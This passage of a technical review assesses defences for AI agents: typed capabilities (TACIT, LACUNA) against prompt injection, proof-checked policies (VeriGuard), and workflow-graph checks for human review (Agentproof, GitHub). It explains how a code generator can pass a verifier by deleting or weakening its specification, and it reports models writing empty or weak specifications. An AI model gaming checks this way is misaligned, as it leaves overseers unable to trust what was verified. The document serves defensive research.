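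The types may not fully explain this result. In the AgentDojo version, most functions that read e-mails, chat messages or reviews return wrapped text, which a separate model processes, so the agent rarely sees the attacker's instructions. The agent's prompt also includes a warning that side effects inside `map` happen immediately, which suggests that actions such as sending money were possible there. If so, the protection came mainly from keeping the text away from the agent.

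This protection may also have made the agent less useful. Odersky and colleagues describe TACIT's task success as comparable to that of CaMeL, an earlier defense that tracks the origin of data at run time. But with o4-mini-high, TACIT completed fewer tasks than CaMeL in all four areas, with a large gap in office work (52.9% against CaMeL's 81.4%). With Gemini 2.5 Pro, the results were mixed, and CaMeL failed almost all the travel tasks.

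### The cost to ordinary tasks

Agents usually act by filling in the fields of a tool call, so having to write typed Scala could make them worse at their jobs. TACIT's results on τ²-bench, a benchmark of customer-service conversations, don't show this. The scores are averages over ten runs per task:

| Tasks solved | Tool calls | TACIT |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b, airline | 43.8% | 45.2% |
| gpt-oss-120b, retail | 53.3% | 57.0% |
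| MiniMax M2.5, airline | 58.4% | 61.0% |
| MiniMax M2.5, retail | 75.1% | 77.5% |
| DeepSeek V3.2, airline | 57.8% | 58.6% |
| DeepSeek V3.2, retail | 74.6% | 75.5% |

Odersky and colleagues attribute the gains to more structured results and to the compiler's feedback. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 real software problems from GitHub, MiniMax M2.5 did slightly worse with TACIT, solving 41.7% instead of 43.3%. The difference is five problems, which could easily be due to chance.

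On τ²-bench, only 0.32% to 7.93% of the agents' code submissions needed a retry, depending on the model and the type of task, and those submissions took an average of 1.06 to 1.39 retries in a row. Many of the errors were unrelated to secrets. For example, agents often wrote "$50" in Scala text where they needed "$$50", since a single dollar sign can introduce a variable.

### LACUNA's typed holes

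In TACIT, a conventional agent sends code to a server. LACUNA, which Zhao and colleagues built at the same university with many of the same authors, makes the agent part of the program. The piece of code that the model has to supply is called a typed hole, because the surrounding program fixes the type of value that it must produce:

```scala
val invoices: List[Invoice] = loadInvoices()
val total: Double = agent("add up the unpaid invoices")
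```

When the running program reaches the second line, LACUNA builds a prompt from the task, the required type (`Double`, a number), the surrounding source code and the variables available at that point. It inserts the model's answer into the surrounding code and compiles the result with the same settings as the original program. By default LACUNA makes three attempts, so the model can revise its answer twice.

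The generated code can contain further holes. For example, a model asked for a report on several topics might write a program that calls a model once per topic and then once more to combine the findings. LACUNA fills and checks each of these holes when the program reaches it. A limit on nesting depth is advisable because the compiler can't distinguish a long task from an endless chain of holes. A programmer's fallback for a failed outer hole also catches failures from holes nested inside that hole, including failures unrelated to the original request. A variant called `agentSafe` avoids this by returning the failure as an ordinary value.

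With capture checking switched on, a hole's position in the program determines the permissions of the code generated there. If only a read-only file capability is available at that point, the code can read the file but can't send its content anywhere, even if the model follows a planted instruction. A hole can also sit inside the `map` method of a classified document. A trusted local model then reads the document before writing the code, and the compiler still requires that code to be pure. In TACIT, by contrast, the untrusted agent has to write its function without knowing what the document contains.

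### How often the compiler says no

About 400 test programs confirmed that LACUNA accepts the well-formed examples and rejects the faulty ones. With real models, the rejection rate varied widely:

| Model | Benchmark | Generated code rejected |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | BrowseComp-Plus | 8.6% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | τ²-bench, retail | 22.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | τ²-bench, retail | 3.2% |
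| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | τ²-bench, telecom | 89% |

Zhao and colleagues suggest that customer-service code is harder to write than search code because it has to combine tool results, earlier turns of the conversation and company policy. At a rejection rate of 89%, the check still keeps faulty code from running, but most turns achieve nothing, so a weak model makes the system slow or useless rather than unsafe.

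LACUNA solved fewer τ²-bench tasks than the baseline agent, although the paper's abstract describes the result as on par. With DeepSeek V4 Flash, LACUNA solved 76.0% of the 392 tasks, and the baseline, which used ordinary tool calls, solved 90.0%, a difference of about 55 tasks. The gap was larger on retail tasks, at 58.8% against 80.9%. With the weaker Gemini model, the totals were closer, at 29.1% for LACUNA and 33.2% for the baseline.

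Compiler rejections don't fully explain the gap. The compiler rejected only 3.2% of Gemini's retail code, yet Gemini solved 43.9% of those tasks with LACUNA and 52.6% with tool calls. Typed Scala itself probably isn't the cause either, because TACIT slightly outperformed tool calls on the same benchmark. LACUNA's replacement of the agent's usual conversation loop may contribute, but this is a guess because the two studies used different models and settings. On BrowseComp-Plus, DeepSeek answered 27.1% of the questions correctly, but Zhao and colleagues report no comparison with an unchecked agent, so the result can't support their claim that checking doesn't reduce accuracy there.

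Zhao and colleagues also ran AgentDojo's attacks on LACUNA. Seven of 949 succeeded with Gemini 2.5 Pro and one of 949 with o4-mini-high. LACUNA did slightly worse than TACIT on this measure, but it completed more of the users' tasks in seven of the eight combinations of model and area. The researchers gave each agent only the capabilities that its task required, but an attacker can still persuade a model to misuse one of those. For example, if the task is to send an e-mail, the types permit it, and a planted instruction may change the e-mail's contents.

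### What the types leave open

Most of the remaining risks come from things that the types don't describe:

- **Wrong answers.** In the airline tasks, the function that cancels a booking takes the booking number as a text. Code that cancels the wrong customer's flight has exactly the right type.
- **Timing.** A pure function can run for a long time if a secret begins with a certain letter and finish at once otherwise. The agent can measure the delay and learn something about the secret. Repeating this with different questions could reveal more.
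- **External commands.** Once generated code starts another program, Scala's types no longer apply to what happens there. Only the list of permitted commands remains as protection, so it should be short and specific, and Odersky and colleagues recommend a sandbox as well.
- **Errors in the trusted parts.** If a programmer marks a function as safe and it secretly writes its input to a log, the compiler will let generated code pass secrets to it. The trusted model must also forget what it has read, which is a matter of how someone operates the service.
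- **Secrets that nobody marked.** TACIT wraps files in designated folders. A password in an ordinary configuration file is plain text to the agent.

A runtime monitor can cover some of these gaps, for instance by limiting how long a program runs. To catch wrong answers, the loop needs functional tests, a more precise specification or a person who checks the result.

### Whether the typed interface is worth writing

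Someone has to write the functions that agents act through and give them correct types. TACIT's reusable part is about 1,000 lines of Scala. Each new area of work also needs an interface, which took a few hundred lines each for the airline and retail tasks, roughly as long as the tool descriptions it replaced. An agent can draft the interface from existing tool descriptions, but a person should review it before any agent uses it, because code inside `map` could call any action that the interface wrongly presents as pure. The compiler adds less than a second per piece of code, much less than the time a model takes to write it.

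The bigger obstacle may be that the tools are immature. Odersky and colleagues call Scala 3 the only production-ready language that tracks capabilities in types, but Scala's documentation describes capture checking, the feature that does this tracking, as "highly experimental and unstable". The Scala project recommends using the nightly version of the compiler to get the latest fixes. A company that adopts the approach now will probably have to update its interface when the language changes. Python would be more convenient for most agent developers, but it lacks the type system the guarantee depends on.

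Another option is a new language designed for agents. *ETAS* (2026) presents one whose compiler tracks the operations an agent may request and can also restrict their order. Capture sets don't restrict order, since they record which capabilities code may use but not when. Developers still have to write an interface to the outside world, and ETAS's guarantees depend on the interface's functions having correct types and on every action passing through them.

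The effort seems most worthwhile for a company whose agents repeatedly handle the same kind of confidential data, because one interface protects thousands of tasks. For a single script that handles nothing secret, a sandbox takes less work and is probably enough.

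## Check generated code against a written policy with a proof

A proof verifier can catch generated code that cancels the wrong customer's flight, which a type checker would miss, if someone writes into the contract that the booking must belong to the customer who asked. A contract's preconditions must be true when a function starts, and its postconditions must be true when the function ends. In the usual notation, {P} C {Q} means that if P is true before the code C runs, C finishes and Q is true afterwards.

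### A refund function

Suppose an agent may approve refunds up to a daily limit. A model writes the following function in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier:

```dafny
method ApproveRefunds(requests: seq<nat>, limit: int) returns (total: int)
  requires limit >= 0
  ensures total <= limit
{
  total := 0;
  for i := 0 to |requests|
    invariant total <= limit
  {
    total := total + requests[i];
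  }
}
```

The line with `requires` is the precondition and the line with `ensures` is the postcondition, which here is the safety condition. The line with `invariant` is a loop invariant, a condition that must be true before the first pass through the loop and after every pass. The verifier needs it because the list can have any length, so it can't follow the loop one pass at a time. Instead, it has to prove three statements:

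| Statement | Formula | Provable? |
|---|---|---|
| The invariant is true at the start | If limit ≥ 0, then 0 ≤ limit | yes |
| Each pass keeps it true | If total ≤ limit, then total + request ≤ limit | no |
| It implies the postcondition | If total ≤ limit, then total ≤ limit | yes |

Dafny gives such formulas to an automatic solver called Z3, which looks for values that make a formula false. The second formula is false for a limit of 100, a total of 80 and a request of 30, because the new total is 110. Dafny therefore rejects the function with a message like this one (the wording is illustrative):

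```
place:    refunds.dfy, line 7
problem:  could not prove that the loop maintains the invariant
          total <= limit
```

The generator can repair the function by replacing the addition inside the loop:

```dafny
    if total + requests[i] <= limit {
      total := total + requests[i];
    }
```

If a request fits, the new condition guarantees that the total stays within the limit, and if it doesn't fit, the total doesn't change. All three statements can now be proved, so the function keeps the total within the limit for every possible list of requests, which no finite number of tests could establish.

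A failed proof doesn't always mean the code is wrong. If the generator deletes the invariant from the repaired function, Dafny rejects the function because it has no information about `total` after the loop. The solver may also run out of time on a true statement. The generator therefore has to write invariants and other proof steps as well as the code, and these can be longer than the code. *VeriContest* (Xie, Pawagi and colleagues, 2026) presents 1,006 programming-contest problems for Verus, a verifier for Rust. Its reference solutions have a median of 33 lines of code and 94 lines of proof.

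Verus also relies on an automatic solver. In Lean, the generator can write the proof itself, and a program called the kernel checks it. Serbanuta, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier*, point out that anyone can recheck a Lean proof from its file, but checking a Verus result requires Verus.

### How VeriGuard derives and enforces a policy

The user of an agent rarely has a formal contract, but may have a rule such as "no e-mails to addresses outside the company". VeriGuard, the Google system from the first section, turns this rule into a small Python function that allows or denies each action the agent proposes. The proof is about this policy function and doesn't cover the agent's own plans or code. Miculicich and colleagues describe these steps before the agent starts:

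1. The user states the rule in ordinary language and supplies a description of the agent, including its task and the data it handles.
2. A model writes the policy function and lists the arguments it needs, such as the recipients of an e-mail. In response to a separate prompt, a model writes constraints as if-then statements, for example that if any recipient is outside the company, the function must deny the action.
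3. A model looks for ambiguities, such as whether a subsidiary counts as part of the company. The user resolves them, or, if no user is available, a model chooses the most plausible reading.
4. A model writes tests for the function and revises the function until it passes or the rounds run out.
5. A model translates the constraints into preconditions and postconditions for Nagini, a verifier for Python. After a failed proof, the model revises the function or the constraints, again for a limited number of rounds.

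No proof is needed at run time. Before each action, a language model extracts the policy function's arguments from the agent's input and output, and the function returns its decision. If the function denies the action, the system can stop the tool call, ask for a new plan, block the whole action, or end the task.

### What the proof added in the experiments

The main experiment used Agent Security Bench, which tests agents in ten areas, such as finance and commerce, against prompt injections, poisoned memories and hidden triggers. Miculicich and colleagues compared VeriGuard with a guardrail that received the same information but simply asked a language model whether an action complied with the policy. The figures are averages over four types of attack:

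| Model | Successful attacks, no defense | Tasks completed, guardrail | Tasks completed, VeriGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 51.9% | 40.2% | 63.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 52.1% | 51.5% | 67.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 63.7% | 44.6% | 57.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 49.9% | 68.3% | 85.1% |

Both defenses reduced successful attacks to 0% with every model, but agents completed more tasks with VeriGuard. This advantage may have little to do with the proof. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, agents completed 44.6% of tasks when VeriGuard only stopped the offending tool call, and 63.3% when it also prompted the agent for a new plan. That gain is almost as large as VeriGuard's lead over the guardrail. Prompting for a new plan without stopping the call let 11.9% of attacks succeed.

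In another test, the researchers added VeriGuard's components one at a time. The policy function alone reduced successful attacks from 53.5% to about 10%, and the rate had already reached 0% before they added the formal proof. The benchmark therefore can't show whether the proof makes the agent safer. A proof might still matter for rare inputs that a benchmark doesn't contain, but testing this would require a different experiment.

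Two smaller benchmarks tested access rules. VeriGuard made no errors on questions about hospital databases. On web tasks that some users were not allowed to perform, its accuracy was 95.1% to 97.2%. It caught at least 99% of violations but denied some permitted actions. AGrail, which relies on a language model's judgment instead of a proof, reached 98.4% accuracy on the same web tasks.

VeriGuard's guarantee also rests on several things that nobody has proved:

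- **The constraints match the rule.** A model writes them, and Miculicich and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee depends on the user checking them. Without a user, it depends on the model's guess about what the rule means.
- **The arguments are correct.** If the model that extracts the recipients overlooks one, the policy function will correctly approve an incomplete list, and the e-mail will go to an outsider.
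- **The monitor receives every action.** The policy function has no effect on an e-mail that the agent sends by some other route.

The first assumption is a weak point for the whole field. Dantas and colleagues cite a benchmark on which only 24.8% to 34.2% of models' translations from ordinary language into a formal planning language had the right meaning. *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* describes a similar system, in which one model translates policy documents and tool descriptions into formal access rules and another criticizes the result.

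### How often models produce a verified program

Writing proofs used to be the main obstacle. In *A benchmark for vericoding*, Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025) gave nine models formal specifications and asked them for code with a proof. At least one of the models solved 82% of the tasks in Dafny, 44% in Verus and 27% in Lean. The best single models did less well, as the first rows of this table show. VeriContest is the benchmark by Xie and colleagues.

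| Model | Task | Attempts | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | Code and proof in Dafny | 5 | 67.5% |
| GPT-5 | Code and proof in Verus | 5 | 30.9% |
| GPT-5 | Code and proof in Lean | 5 | 17.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | VeriContest: proof only, in Verus | 1 | 13.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | VeriContest: specification, code and proof | 1 | 6.8% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | VeriContest: proof only, in Verus, for the 50 problems with the longest reference proofs | up to 10 | 98% |
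| Claude Opus 5.5 | VeriContest: proof only, in Lean | up to 40 official checks | 100% |

Bursuc and colleagues allowed ten attempts instead of five on one difficult subset. The last two rows come from Serbanuta and colleagues, who work for Asymptotic, which built the Lean-based verifier in the study.

Part of the improvement comes from the verifier's messages. On 200 VeriContest problems, Xie and colleagues compared ten independent attempts with ten rounds of repair, in which the model received its last proof and the errors the verifier reported. GPT-5.5 solved 20.5% of the problems with independent attempts and 48.5% with repair. The gain per round shrank from 7 percentage points in the second round to 1.5 in the tenth. The weakest model, GLM-4.7-Flash, gained nothing from repair, so the messages only help a model that can already write such proofs.

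Newer models explain another part. Claude Opus 5.5 solved 18 of the 50 Verus problems on its first attempt, though it may have recalled some of the reference proofs, which had been public since May 2026. Recall is less of a concern for the Lean run, since no Lean proofs of these theorems existed. But the agents in that run could use Lean as often as they liked between official checks, so the 71% of proofs that passed the first official check weren't all first attempts. A proof typically took 3.4 minutes and cost $1.20. Serbanuta and colleagues don't yet know how much of this success carries over to their customers' software, where someone has to write the specifications from scratch.

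For short programs with a good specification, writing the proof may no longer be a serious obstacle. Writing the specification is harder. GPT-5.5 wrote correct code for 97.5% of the VeriContest problems but a correct specification for only 57.2%. The next-best model, Claude Opus 4.7, wrote a correct specification for 27.2%.

### A proof of too little

A proof shows only that the code meets its specification. If the generator writes both, it can get a faulty program accepted by changing the specification. The first version of the refund function, which ignores the limit, would pass after any of these changes:

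| Change | Why the verifier accepts the function |
|---|---|
| Delete the postcondition and the invariant | Nothing about the limit remains to be proved |
| Add a precondition that the list of requests is empty | The proof covers only the case in which the function does nothing |
| Begin the function by assuming that `false` is true | Everything follows from a contradiction |

Models often write empty specifications when the setup doesn't require more. In *Verified but Vacuous*, Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026) rebuilt an earlier system that writes programs in Dafny and translates them into Python. They ran it with Claude Opus 4.7 ten times on each of the 164 short programming problems in HumanEval. Dafny accepted 99.1% of the programs, but 94.7% of the accepted programs had no postcondition. The model was following the example in its prompt, which had none either. Most of the programs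 worked, with 92.6% passing the basic tests, but Dafny's acceptance was almost no evidence of that.

Weak specifications are harder to notice than empty ones. In an example from *Verus-SpecGym* (2026), two numbers must have no common divisor greater than 1, but GPT-5.3-Codex required only that they not both be even, which also allows 3 and 6. *Re:Form* (2025) analyzed 115 failures of a small model trained to write Dafny and found 60 weak specifications and only 4 trivial ones.

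A specification can also reproduce a mistake in the code. *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (2026) examined specifications that models wrote for faulty programs. When the verifier accepted a faulty program, the cause was more often a specification that repeated the program's error than one that was too weak to catch it. For GPT-5.4 mini, the counts were 17 against 12 in one group of programs and 21 against 13 in another. VeriGuard may have this problem, because its prompt for revised constraints includes the previous policy function. Its loop can also change the constraints after a failed proof, so in principle it could weaken the contract instead of correcting the code.

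A contract may omit requirements that its language doesn't cover. *AxDafny* (2026) reports that its system produced verified solutions for 52 of 100 medium-difficulty contest problems, but only 6 of those solutions passed the contest's tests. Of the rest, 44 were too slow and 2 used too much memory.

### Ways to protect the specification

One remedy is to have someone other than the generator write the specification, and to prevent the generator from changing it. Serbanuta and colleagues accept a proof only if its theorem is byte-for-byte identical to the one they supplied. This stops the generator from weakening the specification, but the original may already be weak. Bursuc and colleagues also did not let the generator change their specifications. When they inspected a sample of successful solutions by hand, they found that about 9% of the specifications were too weak and another 15% were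 poor translations.

Testing the specification can reveal such flaws by checking whether the postcondition rejects a wrong output for a given input. For the refund function, suppose the limit is 100 and the only request is for 30. The correct total is 30, but the postcondition `total <= limit` also accepts 0, so a function that never approves anything would pass. The generator could then add that the total must equal the sum of all requests if that sum is within the limit. When Xie and colleagues tested their postconditions this way, they found 60 incomplete ones, although human experts review the specifications during construction. Their tool could convert 85% of the postconditions into runnable tests, and people had to check the others.

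*Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations Using LLMs* (2026) describes a system that has Dafny try to prove statements that should be unprovable. If Dafny proves one, the model receives an error message and tries again. Another approach introduces small faults into the code and counts how many the specification detects. In an example from *Spec-Harness* (2026), an exact specification scored 0.94, a weak one 0.36 and an empty one 0.09. The score ranks the specifications but doesn't identify what the generator should change. Proving that a generated specification is equivalent to a trusted one would be more conclusive, but *How Powerful are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?* (2026) notes that even the best models rarely succeed at this.

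Vempaty and colleagues use a faster check that looks only at the form of the contract. It requires at least one postcondition to mention a definition from a separate specification file, and it takes less than 10 milliseconds. In their system, it rejected about 27% of the components that Dafny had accepted. The check can reject a good postcondition that the generator wrote directly into the code, and it accepts a definition that is always true. Among programs that passed both this check and the verifier, 11.5% on one Rust benchmark and 14.8% on another still failed hidden tests. Weak specifications are a likely cause, but errors in translation or in the tests could also contribute.

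Unproved assumptions are the easiest problem to prevent, because the verifier can detect them automatically. Xie and colleagues run Verus with an option that forbids them, and Serbanuta and colleagues allow only Lean's three standard axioms. Bursuc and colleagues search the generated code for known ways of bypassing the verifier. They also inspected some solutions by hand and found no cheating that these checks had missed, but they inspected only five for each combination of language and source. Banning unproved assumptions does not prevent weak postconditions, which don't need them.

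A safety policy's specification doesn't have to be complete. A refund function that always returns 0 is useless, but it never exceeds the limit, and an ordinary test would show that it approves no refunds. A full specification can be almost as long as the program (the median in VeriContest is 26 lines), but the refund limit takes one line that a manager could check. It therefore seems sensible for a person to write or approve a few short safety conditions, keep the generator from changing them, and use independent tests to check whether the program does its job.

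## Check a workflow graph before any step runs

A manager could approve a short safety condition such as "A person must review every e-mail before it goes out," but proving that an ordinary program meets it may take many lines. If the generator writes its plan as a workflow graph, a checker can often use a simple search to test whether the plan meets the condition, because the graph has a finite number of steps and its arrows show every order in which they can happen.

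### What the checker receives

Xavier and colleagues define a workflow graph as G = (V, E, κ_V, κ_E, T, v₀, V_f), where:

- V is the set of nodes, and E is the set of edges, each leading from one node to another.
- κ_V assigns each node a kind: entry, exit, tool, language model, router, human, subgraph or pass-through.
- κ_E assigns each edge a kind: direct, conditional, parallel or loop.
- T lists the tools that each tool node may call.
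- v₀ is the single entry node, and V_f is the set of exit nodes.

Every run of the workflow follows a path that starts at v₀. Take an assistant that answers e-mails:

```
start         ->  classify
classify      ->  route
route         ->  draft_urgent     (if urgent)
route         ->  draft_normal     (otherwise)
draft_urgent  ->  human_review
human_review  ->  send
draft_normal  ->  send
send          ->  end
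```

Here `route` is a router, `human_review` is a human node, and `send` is a tool node that declares the tool `send_email`. A language model does the classifying and drafting.

Developers rarely write down a graph in this form. They use frameworks, which describe workflows in different ways. In LangGraph, the developer adds nodes and edges one by one, while in Google's ADK, the developer nests agents inside other agents. Xavier and colleagues' tool, Agentproof, automatically extracts the graph from workflows written in these two frameworks, CrewAI or AutoGen. General-purpose checkers such as SPIN could verify the same properties, but someone would first have to translate the workflow into SPIN's language, which takes about 60 lines for an e-mail workflow with eight nodes. *AgentFlow* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) builds a related kind of graph from the source code of agent programs,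 which mix ordinary code with a framework's own rules for models, prompts and tools.

### Six structural checks

Agentproof's structural checks use only the shape of the graph and the types of its nodes and edges. Several use breadth-first search, which starts at the entry node, follows every outgoing edge to find new nodes, does the same from each of those, and stops when it finds no more.

| Requirement | How the checker tests it | E-mail graph |
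|---|---|---|
| The workflow can reach every exit | Search forward from the entry and see whether every exit turns up | pass |
| Every reachable node can reach an exit | Search backward from the exits and look for reachable nodes that don't turn up | pass |
| There are no dead ends | Look for nodes, other than exits, without an outgoing edge | pass |
| Routers only make choices | Look for edges that leave a router and aren't conditional | pass |
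| A human node exists | Look for at least one node of the kind "human" | pass |
| Tool nodes declare their tools | Look for tool nodes with an empty list of tools | pass |

The backward search finds a fault that the dead-end check misses. In one of the test workflows, several agents take turns brainstorming and never stop. Each agent has a successor, so there is no dead end, but none has a path to the exit.

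A missing human node is a fault only if the user's policy requires one, so Agentproof lets the user switch that requirement on or off. The other five faults are usually mistakes in any workflow, although a developer may occasionally want a dead end, for instance to halt the workflow after an error.

### The branch that skips the review

The e-mail graph passes all six checks, yet it sends normal e-mails without a review. The check for a human node passes because `human_review` exists, even though only urgent e-mails go through it.

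Xavier and colleagues offer a stricter version as an option. The user names the sensitive tools, in this case `send_email`. The checker then removes every human node from the graph, together with its edges, and searches from the start again. If the search still reaches a sensitive tool, there is a path to that tool that avoids every reviewer. For the e-mail graph without `human_review`, the search goes as follows:

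| Node the search examines | New nodes it finds |
|---|---|
| `start` | `classify` |
| `classify` | `route` |
| `route` | `draft_urgent`, `draft_normal` |
| `draft_urgent` | none, because its only edge led to `human_review` |
| `draft_normal` | `send` |

The search reaches `send`, so the coverage check fails. For each node, the checker has recorded the node from which it got there. Following these records back from `send` gives the witness trace, a concrete path that breaks the rule:

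```
start -> classify -> route -> draft_normal -> send
```

From this trace, the generator can identify the last edge in the normal branch as the one that skips the review. It can fix this by replacing the edge from `draft_normal` to `send` with one from `draft_normal` to `human_review`. When the checker removes `human_review` again, neither drafting node has an outgoing edge, so the search can't reach `send` and the check passes.

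The repair fails if the generator adds the edge to `human_review` but keeps the old one, because the same witness trace is still possible. If it deletes the old edge and adds nothing, the coverage check passes, but `draft_normal` becomes a dead end, which the structural checks report. So it is worth rerunning all the checks after each revision, not only the one that failed.

The repaired graph still has a weakness that the coverage check doesn't detect. The only edge from `human_review` leads to `send`, so a reviewer who objects to a draft can't stop it from being sent. The graph needs a second edge from the review back to a drafting step, and a runtime monitor has to confirm that the reviewer approved the e-mail before the workflow moves to `send`.

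### Combine a rule about order with the graph

Suppose the developer extends the repaired graph so that the assistant can send a follow-up:

```
send            ->  draft_followup
draft_followup  ->  send
```

The coverage check still passes, because the search can't reach `send` without `human_review`. But a person reviews only the first e-mail, and the follow-up is sent without review. The rule has to require a review after every draft and before the next send.

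A checker can represent this rule as a small automaton, a machine with a few states that changes state when certain events occur. It starts in the state "unreviewed":

| State | After a draft | After a review | After a send |
|---|---|---|---|
| unreviewed | unreviewed | reviewed | violation |
| reviewed | unreviewed | reviewed | unreviewed |

Other events don't change the state, and the automaton never leaves the "violation" state. Sending an e-mail in the "reviewed" state uses up the approval, so the next e-mail needs a new approval.

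A runtime monitor could run this automaton on a single execution, as in Schneider's example of a rule against sending messages after reading a file. To cover every path in advance, the checker searches over pairs of a node and a state. Whenever the search follows an edge to a new node, it also updates the state. For the graph with the follow-up, it finds this path:

| Node | State after the node |
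|---|---|
| `start`, `classify`, `route` | unreviewed |
| `draft_normal` | unreviewed |
| `human_review` | reviewed |
| `send` | unreviewed |
| `draft_followup` | unreviewed |
| `send` | violation |

The search continues past the second `send` because it reaches that node in a different state. An ordinary search would have stopped there, having already visited the node. The search must still end, because nine nodes and three states allow at most 27 node-state pairs. The path to the violation is again a witness trace, and the repair is to route `draft_followup` to `human_review`.

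Xavier and colleagues prove that this method is sound. Every execution follows some path in the graph, so if no path leads to a violation, no execution does either. The proof depends on the extracted graph matching the workflow that runs.

Agentproof has a small language for rules about order, with seven forms that it translates into automata. None of these forms can require that something happened earlier, so a user who wants "review before send" has to supply an automaton like the one above. The most similar form requires a review to follow a draft, but its automaton reports a violation only when a second draft occurs before the review. It would accept the original e-mail graph, where the normal branch drafts once, sends and ends. As with the customer who must eventually get a service, the review could still come until the run ends. One of the paper's sample policies for software releases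 uses this form to require an approval after the deployment, which is too late to prevent a bad deployment.

The language can also limit the number of steps between two events. A rule requiring a review within one step of the draft would catch the normal branch, but it would also reject a workflow that checks spelling between the draft and the review.

### What the evaluation measured

Xavier and colleagues tested Agentproof on 18 workflows of 5 to 12 nodes each. They found structural defects in 5 of them (27% by the paper's rounding): two had dead ends, one couldn't reach its exit, one had a router with unconditional edges, and one had a tool node without declared tools. Ten workflows (55%) had no human node although the policy required one.

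These percentages don't show how common such faults are in practice, because the researchers wrote the workflows themselves and deliberately included known mistakes. The result shows that the tool can find the faults it was built to find. The 55% figure also depends on applying the review requirement to every workflow, including some with little at stake. The researchers counted one of the ten as a false alarm and report a precision of 75%, which implies that only three were clear violations and the other six were debatable. The 55% figure could also be too low, because the check tested only whether a workflow had a human node. A workflow like the e-mail example, with a review on only one branch, would have counted as compliant.

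One comparison supports searching the graph instead of relying on trial runs. The researchers simulated ten random runs of each workflow and checked 15 rules about the order of steps, both on those runs and on every path through the graph. For two common types of rule, the graph search found every violation that the runs revealed. It also found a missing review that, by chance, none of the runs exposed. All 15 rules could be written in Agentproof's language, but the same researchers designed the language and wrote the rules.

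Speed is unlikely to be a problem. The structural checks took about 0.1 seconds on an artificial graph with 5,000 nodes, far more than any of the test workflows had. That time excludes the search over pairs of graph nodes and automaton states, but for a given automaton the number of pairs grows only in proportion to the size of the graph. Dantas and colleagues rate the certainty of the evidence for fast defect detection as "Very Low", the lowest level on their scale, because it comes from one study with 18 workflows.

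### Where the graph and the run differ

The search treats every path in the graph as possible, including paths that no real input would take. Suppose one router sends e-mails with attachments to a reviewer and lets the others skip the review. A later router sends e-mails with attachments to `send` and archives the rest. No e-mail can skip the review and still go out, but the graph contains such a path, so the checker raises a false alarm. The generator can avoid this false alarm by using one router with two separate branches. Xavier and colleagues have not measured how often such false alarms occur.

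Wrong node kinds are more dangerous, because they can make the check miss violations. For LangGraph, Agentproof recognizes a human node by the word "human" in its name. It would treat a node called `manager_approval` as a model step and raise a false alarm. It would also count a node called `humanize_tone`, in which a model makes a draft sound friendlier, as a human review, so unreviewed e-mails could pass the check. Apart from this problem with human nodes, the extractors made no errors on nodes and edges in 27 small test cases, but the researchers have yet to test them on the variety of real projects. They plan to look for the markers LangGraph uses to pause a workflow for input. If a model writes the graph, it also chooses the names, so the developer should supply the list of steps that count as reviews.

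A correct graph also reveals little about the content that moves through it. *Lean4Agent* (2026) addresses part of this problem with a system that models workflows in the proof language Lean. Each step has preconditions and postconditions, and the checker verifies that every step's preconditions hold when the workflow reaches it. In the e-mail example, this could show that a drafting step needs the customer's order number but no earlier step looks it up. The checker assumes that when a step's preconditions hold, the model can produce a result that meets the postconditions. The checker therefore finds gaps in the plan but doesn't detect when a model looks up the wrong order.

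Finally, the graph may change from the reusable template to the one the system uses for a particular run, a distinction that Yue, Bhandari and colleagues (2026) draw in *From Static Templates to Dynamic Runtime Graphs*. If the run only leaves out some of the template's edges, a rule of the form "never send without a review" still holds, because every remaining path was already in the template. But a step may no longer be able to reach an exit, so the checks for exits and dead ends need repeating. If the run adds an edge or a node, the rule about reviews may also fail.

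A workflow that varies from run to run can still be easy to check. Yue and colleagues list 23 representative methods for dynamic workflows, and 12 of them choose or generate the whole graph before the run starts. A checker can examine each of these graphs in full, though it must repeat the check for every run. Most of the other methods revise the graph during the run, so the first check can't cover what they add later.

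### What GitHub checks at compilation

GitHub Agentic Workflows is a system for running agents on software projects, for example to answer bug reports or propose changes to the code. The developer describes the task in a text file with some settings at the top, and a compiler turns this into a workflow that GitHub can run. GitHub's *Security Architecture* divides the protection between compilation and run time. Some of the compilation rules in this table apply in strict mode:

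| Concern | At compilation | During the run |
|---|---|---|
| Network access | Reject workflows that don't state their network settings or that use wildcards for domains | A firewall lets the agent contact only the listed domains |
| Changes to the project | Reject workflows that give the agent permission to write | Store the changes that the agent proposes, and apply them in a separate job |
| Outside components | Fix each component to an exact version and scan for known risks | Run tool servers in isolated containers |
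| Untrusted text | Allow only approved expressions in the workflow file | Clean up text from bug reports and comments before the agent reads it |

The compiler also rejects unknown settings and values of the wrong type. If it finds a violation, it reports an error and produces no workflow.

Agentproof searches for paths that avoid a review, whereas GitHub's compiler builds the workflow in stages so that a check comes before any change, and the developer doesn't have to remember to add an edge to the review. The agent has read-only access and can only propose actions, such as a change to the code. After it finishes, a separate job checks the proposal for leaked passwords, malicious code and policy breaches. Another job with write permission applies the change only if the proposal passes.

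By default, the reviewer is a second AI agent that runs on the same AI engine as the first but has different instructions. It may miss a malicious change, and two agents built on the same model could make the same mistake. Compilation guarantees only that the review happens. GitHub states that the compilation layer "does not constrain runtime behavior", so the firewall and isolated containers are also needed.

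Some small projects apply the same idea to workflows that an agent writes for itself. In Remora, the agent submits a workflow as structured data, and a compiler returns errors and warnings, each with a code and a location, so the agent can correct the workflow in the same turn. *GraphARC*, which builds on LangGraph, runs a graph proposed by a model only if a checker admits it, and the checker gives reasons when it refuses one.

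### Plans that the agent assembles as it goes

Many agents never produce a complete graph because they choose each step after seeing the result of the last. Dantas and colleagues report that none of the studies in their survey gives sound guarantees before execution for plans built this way. They call checking before execution "structurally inapplicable" to such agents and recommend runtime monitoring instead.

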